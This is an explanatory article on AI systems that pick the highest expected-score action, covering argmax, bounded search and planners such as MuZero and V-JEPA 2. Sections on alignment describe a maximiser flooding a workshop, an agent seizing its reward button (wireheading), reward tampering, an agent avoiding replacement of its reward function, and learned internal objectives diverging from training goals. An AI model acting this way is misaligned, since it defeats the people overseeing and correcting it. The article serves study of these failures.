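# AI systems that predict the score of each action and choose the highest: the model, its failures and its place in alignment

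## What is a system that predicts scores and picks the best action?

A common model of goal-directed artificial intelligence (AI) has three parts. An outcome predictor estimates what each available action would lead to, a scoring function gives each outcome a number, and a search returns the action with the highest average score. *Simple Decisions*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022) by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, credits the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli with introducing this way of choosing actions in 1738 and treats it as the definition of a rational decision. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, adopted the model to reason about machines more capable than any that existed at the time.

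One illustration of such a system comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, turns the scene into a programming exercise in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), the transcript of a talk at Google. Mickey first writes a scoring function, which is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. He then writes a program that takes an action as input and calculates the average score to expect if the broom takes that action. Last, he writes a function that spends some time looking through the actions and outputs one with a relatively high predicted score. Soares calls this function "sorta-argmax" because there may not be time to evaluate every action.

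The broom came from an earlier talk at Stanford University by Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI. In the slides, *AI Alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the robot calculates the expected score of every action and outputs the argmax, the action with the highest expected score. Real systems with many options have to use something closer to Soares's "sorta" version, but Yudkowsky's is easier to define exactly.

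### The parts and the formula

The *action set*, A, holds the options the system can choose among. An option may be a single movement of the broom, a *plan* (a sequence of actions fixed in advance) or a *policy* (a rule that gives the next action for whatever the system has observed so far). The *outcome predictor* gives the probability of each outcome o given each action a, written P(o | a). Engineers call it a world model when the system learns it from data and it covers many steps. The *scoring function*, U, gives each outcome a number. Decision theorists call it a utility function, and engineers call it an objective or, with the sign reversed, a cost.

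The *expected score* of an action is the average score of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its predicted probability. *Argmax* is the operation that returns the option with the highest value. It differs from the maximum, which is the value itself: if the best expected score on offer is 0.8 and carrying one bucket attains it, the maximum is 0.8 and the argmax is carrying one bucket. Together these give the one-step formula:

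$$a^* = \underset{a \in A}{\operatorname{arg\,max}} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The textbook version also includes what the system has observed before it acts. In an example from *Simple Decisions*, a traveller who has seen a forecast decides whether to pack an umbrella. Rain with an umbrella scores −0.1, rain without one −1, sun with one 0.9 and sun without one 1. When the forecast is rain, it rains 90% of the time, so packing the umbrella has an expected score of 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and leaving it has 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. A forecast of sun is right 80% of the time, which gives expected scores of 0.70 for packing and 0.60 for leaving. The traveller therefore packs the umbrella under either forecast.

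A computer can solve small problems of this kind by brute force. The textbook's algorithm starts with no action and a best score of minus infinity. For each possible decision, it gets the probabilities of the outcomes from the predictor, multiplies each probability by the value of its outcome, and adds the results. It keeps the decision if the total beats the best so far. If two decisions tie for the highest score, the formula permits either. *Making decisions*, a chapter of university course notes, recommends picking between them at random, partly to protect against small errors in the scores.

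The scoring function's scale and zero point are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant, or adding the same number to every score, doesn't change the ranking of actions. Using an average, however, is a substantive choice. *Making Simple Decisions* (2011), a set of lecture slides, asks why a decision-maker should not add up the cubes of the scores or minimise the worst-case loss instead. The usual answer is that certain constraints on preferences, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formulated in 1944, imply a scoring function whose value for a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores.

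The symbol P(o | a) also hides a choice. Suppose that, in the records the predictor learns from, brooms poured heavily mostly when the cauldron leaked. Heavy pouring then goes together with empty cauldrons, and a predictor that copied the pattern would mark heavy pouring down, although pouring is what fills cauldrons. Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability, in which the action counts as a piece of evidence about the world. Causal decision theory asks for the probability of the outcome if the system intervenes and sets the action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, expresses the difference as one of updating: a causal planner revises its beliefs about the world only on what it perceives, while an evidential planner revises them on its own actions too. The paper builds on the evidential reading, so the question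 is not a settled one. (More data from the same records would not remove the broom's trouble; the predictor needs to include the leak.)

At a deeper level, the model assumes that results are a function of actions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that argmax takes such a function as input, which suits a player holding a game controller much better than a machine inside the world it acts on. If such a machine can predict its own choice with certainty, every other action has probability zero, and the conditional probability of an outcome given one of those actions is 0/0, which is undefined. For the broom, we can safely ignore this problem and treat what happens in the workshop as a function of what the broom does.

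### A goal that looks finite

Suppose the broom has four options and its predictor gives the probabilities below, which are made up for illustration. A full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so the expected score of each action equals the probability that the cauldron ends up full.

| Action | Probability of a full cauldron | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0 |
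| Pour one measured load | 0.95 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 |
| Pour one load, check, and top up | 0.99 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 |
| Pour without stopping | 0.999 | 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999 |

Argmax selects the action "pour without stopping", which scores 0.009 higher than the next best action. A much smaller margin would have given the same result, because argmax depends only on which score is highest.

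Mickey's scoring function concerns only one cauldron, never exceeds 1, and gives no extra points for extra buckets. On Soares's account, the problem comes from maximizing the expected score. If a system gives a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full and still has resources to spare, any use of them that raises the probability a little further also raises its expected score. For example, the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might require water slightly above the brim. One of Yudkowsky's slides shows this as an inequality, with the expected utility of a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron greater than that of a 99.9% chance. In MIRI's transcript of *AI Alignment*, he adds that a scoring function of ones and zeros does not imply that the system will put in a finite amount of effort and then be satisfied.

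This conclusion holds only if the predictor never gives a probability of exactly 1 and at least one available action raises that probability, even slightly. If the predictor rounded every probability of 0.99 or more up to 1, the last two rows of the table would tie. Even then, the formula would permit the flood as readily as the careful top-up, because it has no rule for stopping.

Making the goal count for less wouldn't help either. If Mickey changed the score for a full cauldron from 1 to 0.001, every figure in the last column would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same, because the scale of the scores is arbitrary. A penalty for effort would change the ranking. Suppose each load takes 0.01 off the score, topping up uses two loads, and pouring without stopping uses fifty. One measured load now comes to 0.94, topping up to 0.97, and pouring without stopping to 0.499,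 so the broom tops up and stops. But it stops there only because Mickey wrote the penalty into the scoring function, and water is just one of a great many things he cares about that the original function left out.

### Goals and capabilities

Because the parts are separate, an engineer can improve one without changing the others. If the broom had a predictor good enough to detect a hairline crack in the cauldron, the predicted probability that one measured load fills it might drop from 0.95 to 0.6. The broom's behaviour might then change, but the scoring function would still assign 1 to a full cauldron and 0 to an empty one. A better search might find an action that Mickey never thought of, such as diverting the river, but it would rank that action by the same rule.

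Alignment researchers call this the orthogonality of goals and capabilities, because the two can vary independently, like a point's positions along the axes of a graph. On Soares's formulation, an observer cannot infer what a system maximises from how good it is at maximising, or the reverse. Yudkowsky's lecture limits his claim to scoring functions that are compact and tractable, so that a system can evaluate them over the world and search for actions that lead to high values. Summaries often omit this restriction, which is needed because no search, however clever, can be guided by a scoring function that no one can compute.

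Some people object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would decide that filling cauldrons is beneath it and stop. Soares replies that a programmer could deliberately build a machine that does this, but could equally build one that doesn't. A program that searches for ever better ways to fill a cauldron will keep searching after a person would have got bored, unless someone adds a limit. This reply seems right, but it concerns which programs are possible and leaves open which ones a given training method tends to produce. Someone can fully accept orthogonality and still expect training to produce systems that are both competent and have decent goals.

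The separation between the predictor and the scoring function is also a little less clean than the formula makes it look. The scoring function applies to outcomes as the predictor describes them, and a better predictor may describe them differently. In an example from Yudkowsky's lecture, designers penalise a system for the number of things its actions disturb. The penalty works while the system has a crude picture of the world. Then the system learns Newton's law of gravitation, under which moving any particle affects every other. The penalty is now the same for every action, so it no longer steers the system away from disruptive ones, even though nobody has changed the scoring function. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of breakdown an ontological crisis and list it among the open problems.

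In this model, a system can predict what its operators want without acting on it, because the predictor is separate from the scoring function. The broom's predictor might forecast with great accuracy that Mickey will be horrified by a flood. That forecast is part of the outcome o, but the score depends only on whether the cauldron is full, so Mickey's horror adds nothing to it. His horror can affect the choice of action only indirectly, if it is likely to make him do something that leaves the cauldron less full. People often suggest that a very intelligent system would understand what its operators meant and would therefore do it, but this confuses the predictor with the scoring function. MIRI's annotated transcript of Soares's talk makes the same distinction: information about human language and concepts in the world model does not "leak out" and alter the objective.

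The notes to that transcript explain why an error in the scoring function is more worrying than an error in the predictor. If the predictor is accurate in testing but wrong in the real world, the system's plans fail and its score falls, so a system that maximises the score has a reason to correct the predictor. False beliefs also make the system less effective, which limits the damage. If the scoring function is wrong, the system still does well by that function's standard, so it has no such reason to correct the error, and the error doesn't make it less competent. Soares concludes that designers need a process by which the scoring function improves with new information, which he calls value learning, and says that no one has a scalable measure of whether such a process is working.

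### Predicting the outcome and predicting the score

Mickey's program takes an action and calculates its expected score. Two different kinds of machine fit that description. Suppose a float in the cauldron sends the broom a signal of 1 when the water reaches the brim. The first machine learns to predict this signal and picks the action with the highest prediction. The second predicts the state of the cauldron and applies the scoring function to that state. Both give the same scores for ordinary pouring, but they give different scores for a fifth action, holding the float up with string. If the string is reliable, the predicted signal is 1 with a probability of, say, 0.9999, and the first machine picks the string over all four options in the table. The second machine predicts a tied float and an empty cauldron, and scores the action 0.

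Demski and Garrabrant discuss the signal-predicting design using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe, and picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. If its programmers deliver the rewards by pressing a button, AIXI's best strategy is to take control of the button, a failure called wireheading. Guarding the button, or sealing it in a box inside the machine, only makes it harder for the agent to take control. It works better to have the box score the predicted outcomes of each plan, because the box then gives a low score to any plan to break into it. Daniel Dewey proposed this second design in 2011 and called it an observation-utility maximizer.

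Other researchers arrived at much the same design from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes agents that simulate the sequence of states likely to follow from each policy and evaluate it with their current reward function, even if that function might later change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function, and traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The design removes one motive for tampering, but some versions add another, because an agent that plans for its own future choices does better by its current reward function if no one replaces that function, so it avoids the user who might. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking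 that the wireheading problem vanishes once the predicted outcomes go through the scoring function itself, but they point out that someone still has to write that function.

A more innocent reason to predict scores directly is that outcomes are hard to predict. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* presents its subject as planning when the system has not been given a model of how the world changes or what the rewards are. Q-learning, one family of methods, uses experience to estimate a single number for each action in each situation, the total reward to expect from then on. Such a system can choose well without explicitly forecasting what will happen, but it no longer has separate parts for prediction and scoring. With separate parts, Mickey could read the forecast of a flood before the broom moved, and he could keep the predictor, write a new scoring function that mentions the floor,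 and run the search again, neither of which he can do with a table of learned totals.

However, it is hard to tell from the outside whether a system only predicts scores or also plans. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, cite TreeQN, a Q-learning system that searches a tree of imagined future states. It outputs a score for each action, but it uses a small planner to calculate those scores.

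### Training objective and internal objective

So far Mickey has written the scoring function by hand. Developers of neural networks also write a function, but they use it to train the network. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the network's parameters so that its outputs score better by this function, which is called the *training objective*. The resulting network did well in training, but it may or may not contain a scoring function of its own. If it does, and uses that function to choose its actions, the function is its *internal objective*. Hubinger and colleagues call the two the base objective and the mesa-objective ("mesa" is Greek for below). The programmers write only the training objective, and the network's actions no longer depend on it once training is over.

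A system's internal objective can differ from its training objective without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The training objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A system whose internal objective gives 1 for reaching something red earns the same scores, so no one can tell from the training results which objective it has. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, a system with the training objective would go to the door, but this one would navigate just as competently to a red object.

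Soares finds a precedent in biology. Natural selection optimised human brains for genetic fitness alone, but humans ended up valuing food, love, beauty and much else that went along with fitness in the ancestral environment. The use of birth control shows that these values can now diverge from fitness. Hubinger and colleagues make the same comparison but warn that they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. The comparison shows that such a mismatch can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often it will happen in neural networks, which arise by a different process.

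The formula at the start of this section therefore describes how a system works inside, and good results alone do not show that a system works that way. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching through any options; its designer did the searching. One can always invent a scoring function that the bottle cap maximises, such as 1 for behaving exactly as it does and 0 for anything else. One can do the same for a brick, but neither function helps predict what the object will do next.

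## How does it choose when there are too many actions to check?

Mickey's broom had four options, so it could check every one. Most real problems have far more, so a system has to use a *bounded search*, which examines only some of the options and returns the best it found. The *candidate generator* is the part that selects which options to examine. What a bounded search gives up is easiest to see by comparison with an agent that checks every option, however many there are, though such an agent so far exists only on paper.

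### An agent that checks everything

The agent in question is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. At step t it takes the action

$$a_t = \underset{a_t}{\operatorname{arg\,max}} \sum_{x_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_T} \sum_{x_T r_T} \big[\, r_t + \cdots + r_T \,\big] \sum_{q \,:\, M(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_T) \,=\, x_1 r_1 \ldots x_T r_T} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a is an action, x an observation, r a reward and T the agent's last time step. M is a universal computer, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is q's length in bits.

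The formula makes most sense from the inside out. The innermost sum runs over every program that takes the actions as input and prints exactly the observations and rewards in question. Each such program is a hypothesis about how the world works, with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. A 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program half as much. Programs that fail to reproduce what AIXI has already seen drop out, which is how it learns. The total weight of the remaining programs plays the part of the outcome predictor's probability. (The weights don't add up to 1, but the correction would be the same for every action, so the argmax ignores it.)

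The term in square brackets is the scoring function, which adds up the rewards, and the rest is the search. The last sum averages the score over everything AIXI might perceive after its final action, and the last max picks the final action with the highest average. Because this max is inside the earlier sums, AIXI works out a separate best final action for every history that might come before it. It then does the same for the step before, and so on back to the present.

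No computer can evaluate this formula, because there are infinitely many programs and some of them run forever. If a program has run for a year without printing the next observation, there is no general method for telling whether it ever will. Running more programs for longer brings the weights closer to their true values, but nobody can tell how close they are. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. In 2009 Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation for a restricted class of environments, and it had some success at a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

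An ideal that nobody can run can still help show how well people understand a problem. In a note to MIRI's transcript, Soares asks whether people would know how to solve a given problem with an arbitrarily large computer. They could solve chess with a program that builds the whole tree of moves and works backwards from the ends. They could also write something like AIXI, which would strongly optimise the future in no particular direction. But Soares says that even then he could not write a program that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, and he concludes that people are more confused about alignment than about capabilities.

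### Plans and policies

Even if the predictor were perfect and needed no compute, finding the plan with the highest score would still be a problem. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans. A computer that checked a billion plans per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

There are far more policies than plans, because a policy has to name an action for every history of observations the system might have when it acts. Suppose each action can have two visible results. The number of possible histories over the 20 steps is then 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^19, or 1,048,575, and with 10 options at each of them there are 10^1,048,575 policies. AIXI's alternation of max and sum avoids listing them all, because it finds the best action for each history separately. But it still has to check 20^20, or about 10^26, complete sequences of actions and results.

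Searching over plans therefore takes less computation, but it can miss a better policy that depends on what the system observes. Suppose the cauldron is equally likely to be small, so that one load fills it and a second floods the floor, or large, so that it needs two loads. The broom has two steps, and it scores 1 for a full cauldron with a dry floor and 0 otherwise. Every plan that pours at least once succeeds with probability 0.5, while the policy "pour, look, and pour again only if there is room" always succeeds.

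A common compromise is to choose a plan, carry out only its first action, look at the result and plan again. This works in the example if the broom happens to pour first. But the plan "wait, then pour" also has an expected score of 0.5, so the search may just as easily return that one, and the broom then wastes a step it needed. A search over plans doesn't count the value of information the system will gain along the way, even if the system replans constantly.

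### Sampling n plans and keeping the best

The simplest bounded search draws n plans from the candidate generator, computes each plan's expected score from the outcome predictor's output, and returns the plan with the highest score. Language model developers use the same method, called best-of-n sampling, when they generate several answers to a question and keep the one a learned scoring function rates highest.

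Success now depends on the share of the generator's proposals that are good, and no longer directly on the size of the action set. If one proposal in a thousand would fill the cauldron, a hundred draws include such a plan about 10% of the time, a thousand draws 63% and five thousand draws 99%. If the task needs one particular option out of ten at each of 20 steps, and the generator draws options at random, the share is one in 10^20, which is too small for sampling to work.

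A search's *selection strength* measures how far up the ranking of candidates its choice lies. The best of n candidates is a one-in-n result, which counts as log₂ n bits of selection, and each further bit halves the share of candidates that do as well. How much the score improves also depends on how varied the candidates' scores are. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 above. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates therefore adds less than the one before. If a generator keeps producing near-copies of one plan, the standard deviation is tiny, and even ten bits of selection improve the score by almost nothing.

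A related measure asks how far selection moves the system away from the generator's own behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, in this case the plans that best-of-n sampling returns and the plans that the generator proposes. Let u be a candidate's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between them, while the best of n draws has the density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the plans that selection returns:

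$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result is in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits.

| Candidates (n) | log₂ n, in bits | KL divergence, in bits | Expected maximum, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 3.24 |

The divergence is smaller than log₂ n because the best of n draws doesn't always come from the top 1/n of the ranking. For large n, it does about 63% of the time. If many plans have the same score, the divergence is smaller still, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

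### Resampling around the best plans

Best-of-n sampling draws every candidate from the same distribution, regardless of how earlier candidates scored. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1997, uses each batch of candidates to improve the next. Suppose the broom has to decide how many litres to pour into a cauldron that holds 40, and the score falls with the distance from 40. The first batch of draws is 5, 12, 20, 31 and 44 litres. The method keeps the best two, 31 and 44, computes their mean (37.5) and standard deviation (6.5), and draws the next batch from a normal distribution with those values. After a few rounds, the draws cluster near 40.

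For a plan with many steps, the method keeps a separate normal distribution for every part of every action. If each round's generator produced only plans as good as the top tenth of the previous round's candidates, ten rounds would give about 33 bits of selection. Best-of-n sampling would need ten billion draws to match that. Real searches achieve less because a normal distribution fits the surviving plans only roughly, and sometimes badly. For example, if half of the good plans go left around a pillar and half go right, their mean goes into the pillar.

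A robot planner from Meta shows the method at work. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network that turns each camera image into a grid of numbers, called features, and a second network of about 300 million parameters that predicts the features of the next image from the robot's movement. The second network learned from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with no labels for tasks, rewards or success. To set a goal, a person shows the system a photograph of the finished task. The planner then looks for the sequence of H actions that solves

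$$\underset{a_1, \ldots, a_H}{\operatorname{arg\,min}} \; \big\lVert \hat{z}_H(a_1, \ldots, a_H) - z_{\text{goal}} \big\rVert_1$$

where ẑ_H stands for the features predicted after H actions, z_goal stands for the features of the photograph, and the double bars add up the absolute differences between them. Because the planner works with a cost, argmin replaces argmax. The predictor gives a single forecast with no probabilities, so there is nothing to average over.

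The search starts with normal distributions of mean 0 and variance 1. It draws a batch of action sequences, keeps those with the best scores, refits the distributions to them and repeats. It returns the final mean, which may be a sequence it never evaluated. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. In the timed comparison, planning each action used ten rounds of 800 samples and took 16 seconds on one graphics card.

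Replanning after each movement makes up for a good deal of prediction error. In one test, the correct movement was 10 cm, but the predicted cost was lowest at about 5 cm. A robot that carried out a long plan without looking again would have stopped well short of the target, but one that replans can keep moving closer. In the reaching tests, the arm came within 4 cm of the target.

The system reached a target position in every trial on two robot arms, in laboratories that did not appear in the training video. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a network that imitates human demonstrations without planning, picked up and placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. These percentages are rough because each laboratory ran only ten trials per task. The experimenters tried several camera positions by hand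 before settling on one that worked.

These successes involved only limited planning. For picking and placing, people supplied photographs of two intermediate goals as well as the final one, and the system switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. The timed search looked just one action ahead. According to *V-JEPA 2*, looking further ahead is hard because prediction errors build up from step to step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

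### Searching a tree with a learned model

In games, actions are separate moves, and averaging two moves is meaningless. A tree search instead starts from the present situation, adds a branch for each move it considers, then adds branches for the moves that could follow. Since it can't follow every branch to the end of the game, it also has to estimate how good the situation is where it stops.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, describe a simple version for Atari video games. One network predicts the next screen, the reward and each move's Q-value, which is the total reward to expect from that move. At each step the search considers only the K moves with the highest Q-values. It predicts where they lead, scores each resulting situation by adding the rewards collected so far to the estimate of those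 still to come, and keeps the K best. After H steps it plays the first move of the path with the highest total.

This requires K²(H − 1) + K calls to the predictor. The games have 18 possible moves, so there are 1,889,568 different five-step sequences, but a five-step search with K set to 3 makes only 39 calls. With K set to 1, the method just plays the move with the highest estimate. Cheng and colleagues also derive a bound on the error of the search's values. Looking further ahead shrinks the part of the error that comes from the estimate at the end, but errors in the predicted states and rewards accumulate. Deeper search therefore helps only if the predictor is accurate enough compared with the estimates it replaces.

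MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, spreads its effort more flexibly. It runs a fixed number of simulations before each move, 800 in chess, Go and shogi and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation starts at the present position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c \, \pi(a \mid s) \, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that tried move a in situation s. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. It depends on the probability π(a | s) that a trained policy network gives the move, the number of simulations N(s) that have passed through the situation, and the number N(s,a) that took this move. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the learned model predicts the reward and the next internal state, and the network estimates the value of continuing from there. The search passes that value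 back up the path and updates the averages. After the last simulation, MuZero chooses a move according to how often it tried each one.

Here the policy network generates the candidate moves, and it strongly affects which one is chosen. If it gives a move a probability of one in a thousand and c is 1.25, the move's bonus after 800 simulations is only about 0.035, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. The search will normally leave such a move untried, even if the move would win the game.

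MuZero also falls between systems that predict outcomes and systems that predict scores. Its developers trained the model to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, but not to reproduce the board or the screen. It plans many steps ahead, but its forecasts are lists of numbers that a person can't easily inspect.

### LeCun's machine that minimises a cost

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, included both kinds of search in his proposal for AI in general, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It describes a machine with a perception module, a world model, a cost module and an actor. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module assigns each state a cost. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total cost, carries out the first part and starts again. LeCun hoped the machine could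 often find these revisions by calculating which small change to the actions would reduce the cost most, without drawing thousands of samples.

The cost has two parts. Designers set the first, the intrinsic cost, and learning never changes it. The second comes from a trained critic, which predicts how much intrinsic cost will follow after the plan ends, much as the value estimate does at the end of a branch in MuZero. Another module, the configurator, adjusts all the others to the task. LeCun also wanted the machine to plan at several levels of detail, and to turn often-repeated plans into quick reactions that need no search.

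The world model in this design is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the features of what comes next and leaves out details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. According to the news site The Decoder, LeCun has called video-generating models such as OpenAI's Sora a dead end on the path to machine intelligence. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes JEPA research as a shift from reconstructing every detail of the future to learning which aspects of it are predictable and relevant.

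*V-JEPA 2* offers some evidence that this saves computation. It reports running the same kind of search with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generation model, which took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples per round. Picking up an object and putting it down would have taken over an hour, and Cosmos never managed it. But the comparison covers only one video model, which was not built to control robots.

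By 2026 the programme had a much larger world model but only some of the other components. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest of this type so far, on data from 12 kinds of robot. Its planner also uses the cross-entropy method, but it gets a single photograph of the final state and no intermediate goals. Planning several steps ahead with the largest model takes several seconds on multiple graphics processors. On a real arm it succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking and placing. The last figure is much lower than the one in *V-JEPA 2*. The setups differ, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the intermediate photographs in *V-JEPA 2* probably supplied much of the plan.

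Better prediction led to better planning. In one simulated task, a kitchen appliance stands between the arm and its target, so the arm must first move away from the target to reach it. With models below 300 million parameters, the arm got stuck on the wrong side. Larger models got around the appliance, but only after Zholus and colleagues trained them to predict ten steps ahead from their own predictions. When the training covered only two steps, a 300-million-parameter model did better than a billion-parameter one. Pushing an object to a new place was harder, and no model managed it until its training used around 10^22 arithmetic operations.

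The cost in *RoboJEPA* is just the distance to a photograph. The planner has no critic and no configurator, and it draws its first candidate movements uniformly at random because it hasn't learned which ones are worth considering. Zholus and colleagues list this random sampling as a limitation. They also expect further progress to need more varied data, since their largest models were already close to the lowest prediction error that the existing data seemed to allow.

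### Good enough, and as good as the machine allows

All these methods are designed to get as close to the maximum as their budget allows. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people and organisations usually set an aspiration level instead, look at options one at a time and take the first that meets it, which he called satisficing. They don't need to compare all the options, or even know what they all are. The level tends to rise when good options are easy to find, and it falls when none turns up.

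Suppose the broom has an aspiration level of 0.95 and goes through its four original options in the order of the table. Doing nothing has an expected score of 0 and fails. Pouring one measured load has an expected score of 0.95 and passes, so the broom stops looking and pours it. In reverse order, the first option would be to pour without stopping, which has an expected score of 0.999 and also passes. Satisficing specifies when to stop searching but not which acceptable option to take, so whether the workshop floods depends on the order in which the generator proposes the options.

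Satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set aspiration level, limits selection strength. If one candidate in 20 meets the level, the search examines 20 candidates on average and applies about 4.3 bits of selection (log₂ 20). A faster computer finds an acceptable option sooner but doesn't increase selection strength. With best-of-n sampling, a faster computer usually means a larger n and more bits. Satisficing loses this advantage if the aspiration level rises whenever searching becomes easy, as Simon thought it did in people.

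A different answer comes from Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, who published *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* in 1995. They didn't ask which action is best, since a machine may be unable to work that out in time. They asked which program is best for a given machine to run:

$$p^* = \underset{p \in \mathcal{P}_M}{\operatorname{arg\,max}} \; V(p, M, E)$$

Here 𝒫_M is the set of programs that can run on machine M, and V is the expected score when M runs program p in the environments E. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program has a higher expected score on the same machine. The time a program spends computing counts against it automatically, because the world keeps changing while it runs. A chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out loses the game, even though its choice is perfect by the standard of the original formula.

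This definition also avoids a regress. A system that searches has to decide how long to search, and if it searches for the answer, it has to decide how long that search should take, and so on. Bounded optimality judges the whole program by its results and doesn't require any step to be rational on its own. The designer now takes the argmax, over programs instead of actions. The winning program may search a little, satisfice, or look up its reactions in a table without calculating an expected score.

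Finding the best program is usually harder than solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian proved that a program was optimal only in simple cases, such as a machine that sorts mail against a deadline. For harder cases they proposed a looser standard, in which a program only has to match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

### The candidate generator carries part of the goal

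If a system checks every option, the scoring function and the predictor determine what it does, apart from ties. If it checks only some, its choice also depends on which options the generator proposes. For example, the broom that flooded the workshop could keep the same scoring function and predictor but have a generator that proposes only doing nothing, pouring one load, and pouring one load with a check and a top-up. Because the generator never proposes pouring without stopping, the best score the broom can find is 0.99, and it tops up the cauldron and stops.

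A planner can find better actions with less computation by starting from a plausible action and checking only a few similar ones. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) describes a planner for robot arms that works this way. A language model that can also interpret images proposes a movement, and a world model generates a video of what would happen. The language model inspects the video and corrects the proposal, for example by raising the gripper so that it clears the rim of a basket. The planner then tests a few similar movements in the same way and picks the one whose predicted result looks best.

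With six candidates, it completed 72% of two-part tasks in simulation and 82% of tasks with rearranged objects. A planner that sampled its candidates with less guidance completed 46% and 50% with 16 candidates, even though Zhang and colleagues let it use the simulator as a perfect predictor. On a third set, of new tasks, the difference was small, 78% against 76%. Good proposals weren't enough by themselves. On a real robot arm, the full planner succeeded in 65% of trials, while the same language model without the predicted videos succeeded in 10%.

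Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the chosen movement falls short of the best one. One term shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of candidates and d is the number of dimensions of the search. Halving this term takes eight times as many candidates in three dimensions and 128 times as many in seven. A second term measures how far the best movement lies beyond the reach of the first proposal and its corrections, and adding candidates within that reach does not reduce it.

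At the extreme, the system accepts the generator's first proposal without any search. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a robot network that can either plan with its own predictions or simply output an action. Without planning, it succeeded in 98.5% of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. Any goal it has in that mode is contained in the habits it learned from demonstrations. When Zhang and colleagues moved the objects in LIBERO tasks to new places, the same kind of network succeeded in none of their trials.

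Choosing from a generator's samples can also limit the errors caused by a flawed scoring function. Suppose a programmer wants a picture of a face and has a network that scores how face-like a picture is. A search that can change every pixel tends to find patterns that score higher than any photograph but look like nothing recognizable. If the programmer instead samples 10,000 pictures from a generator trained on photographs of faces and keeps the one with the highest score, the result should still look like a face, even though choosing one picture from 10,000 applies about 13 bits of selection.

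How far to rely on this depends on whether the generator can never propose the bad option or only rarely does. Suppose it proposes endless pouring once in 10,000 draws, and nothing else scores as high. Best-of-n sampling then floods the workshop in about 1% of runs with 100 candidates, 10% with 1,000, 63% with 10,000 and almost always with 100,000. A faster computer that checks more candidates could therefore make a safe broom dangerous, even if nothing else changed. There is also no general reason to expect a bounded search to overlook harmful plans more often than careful ones.

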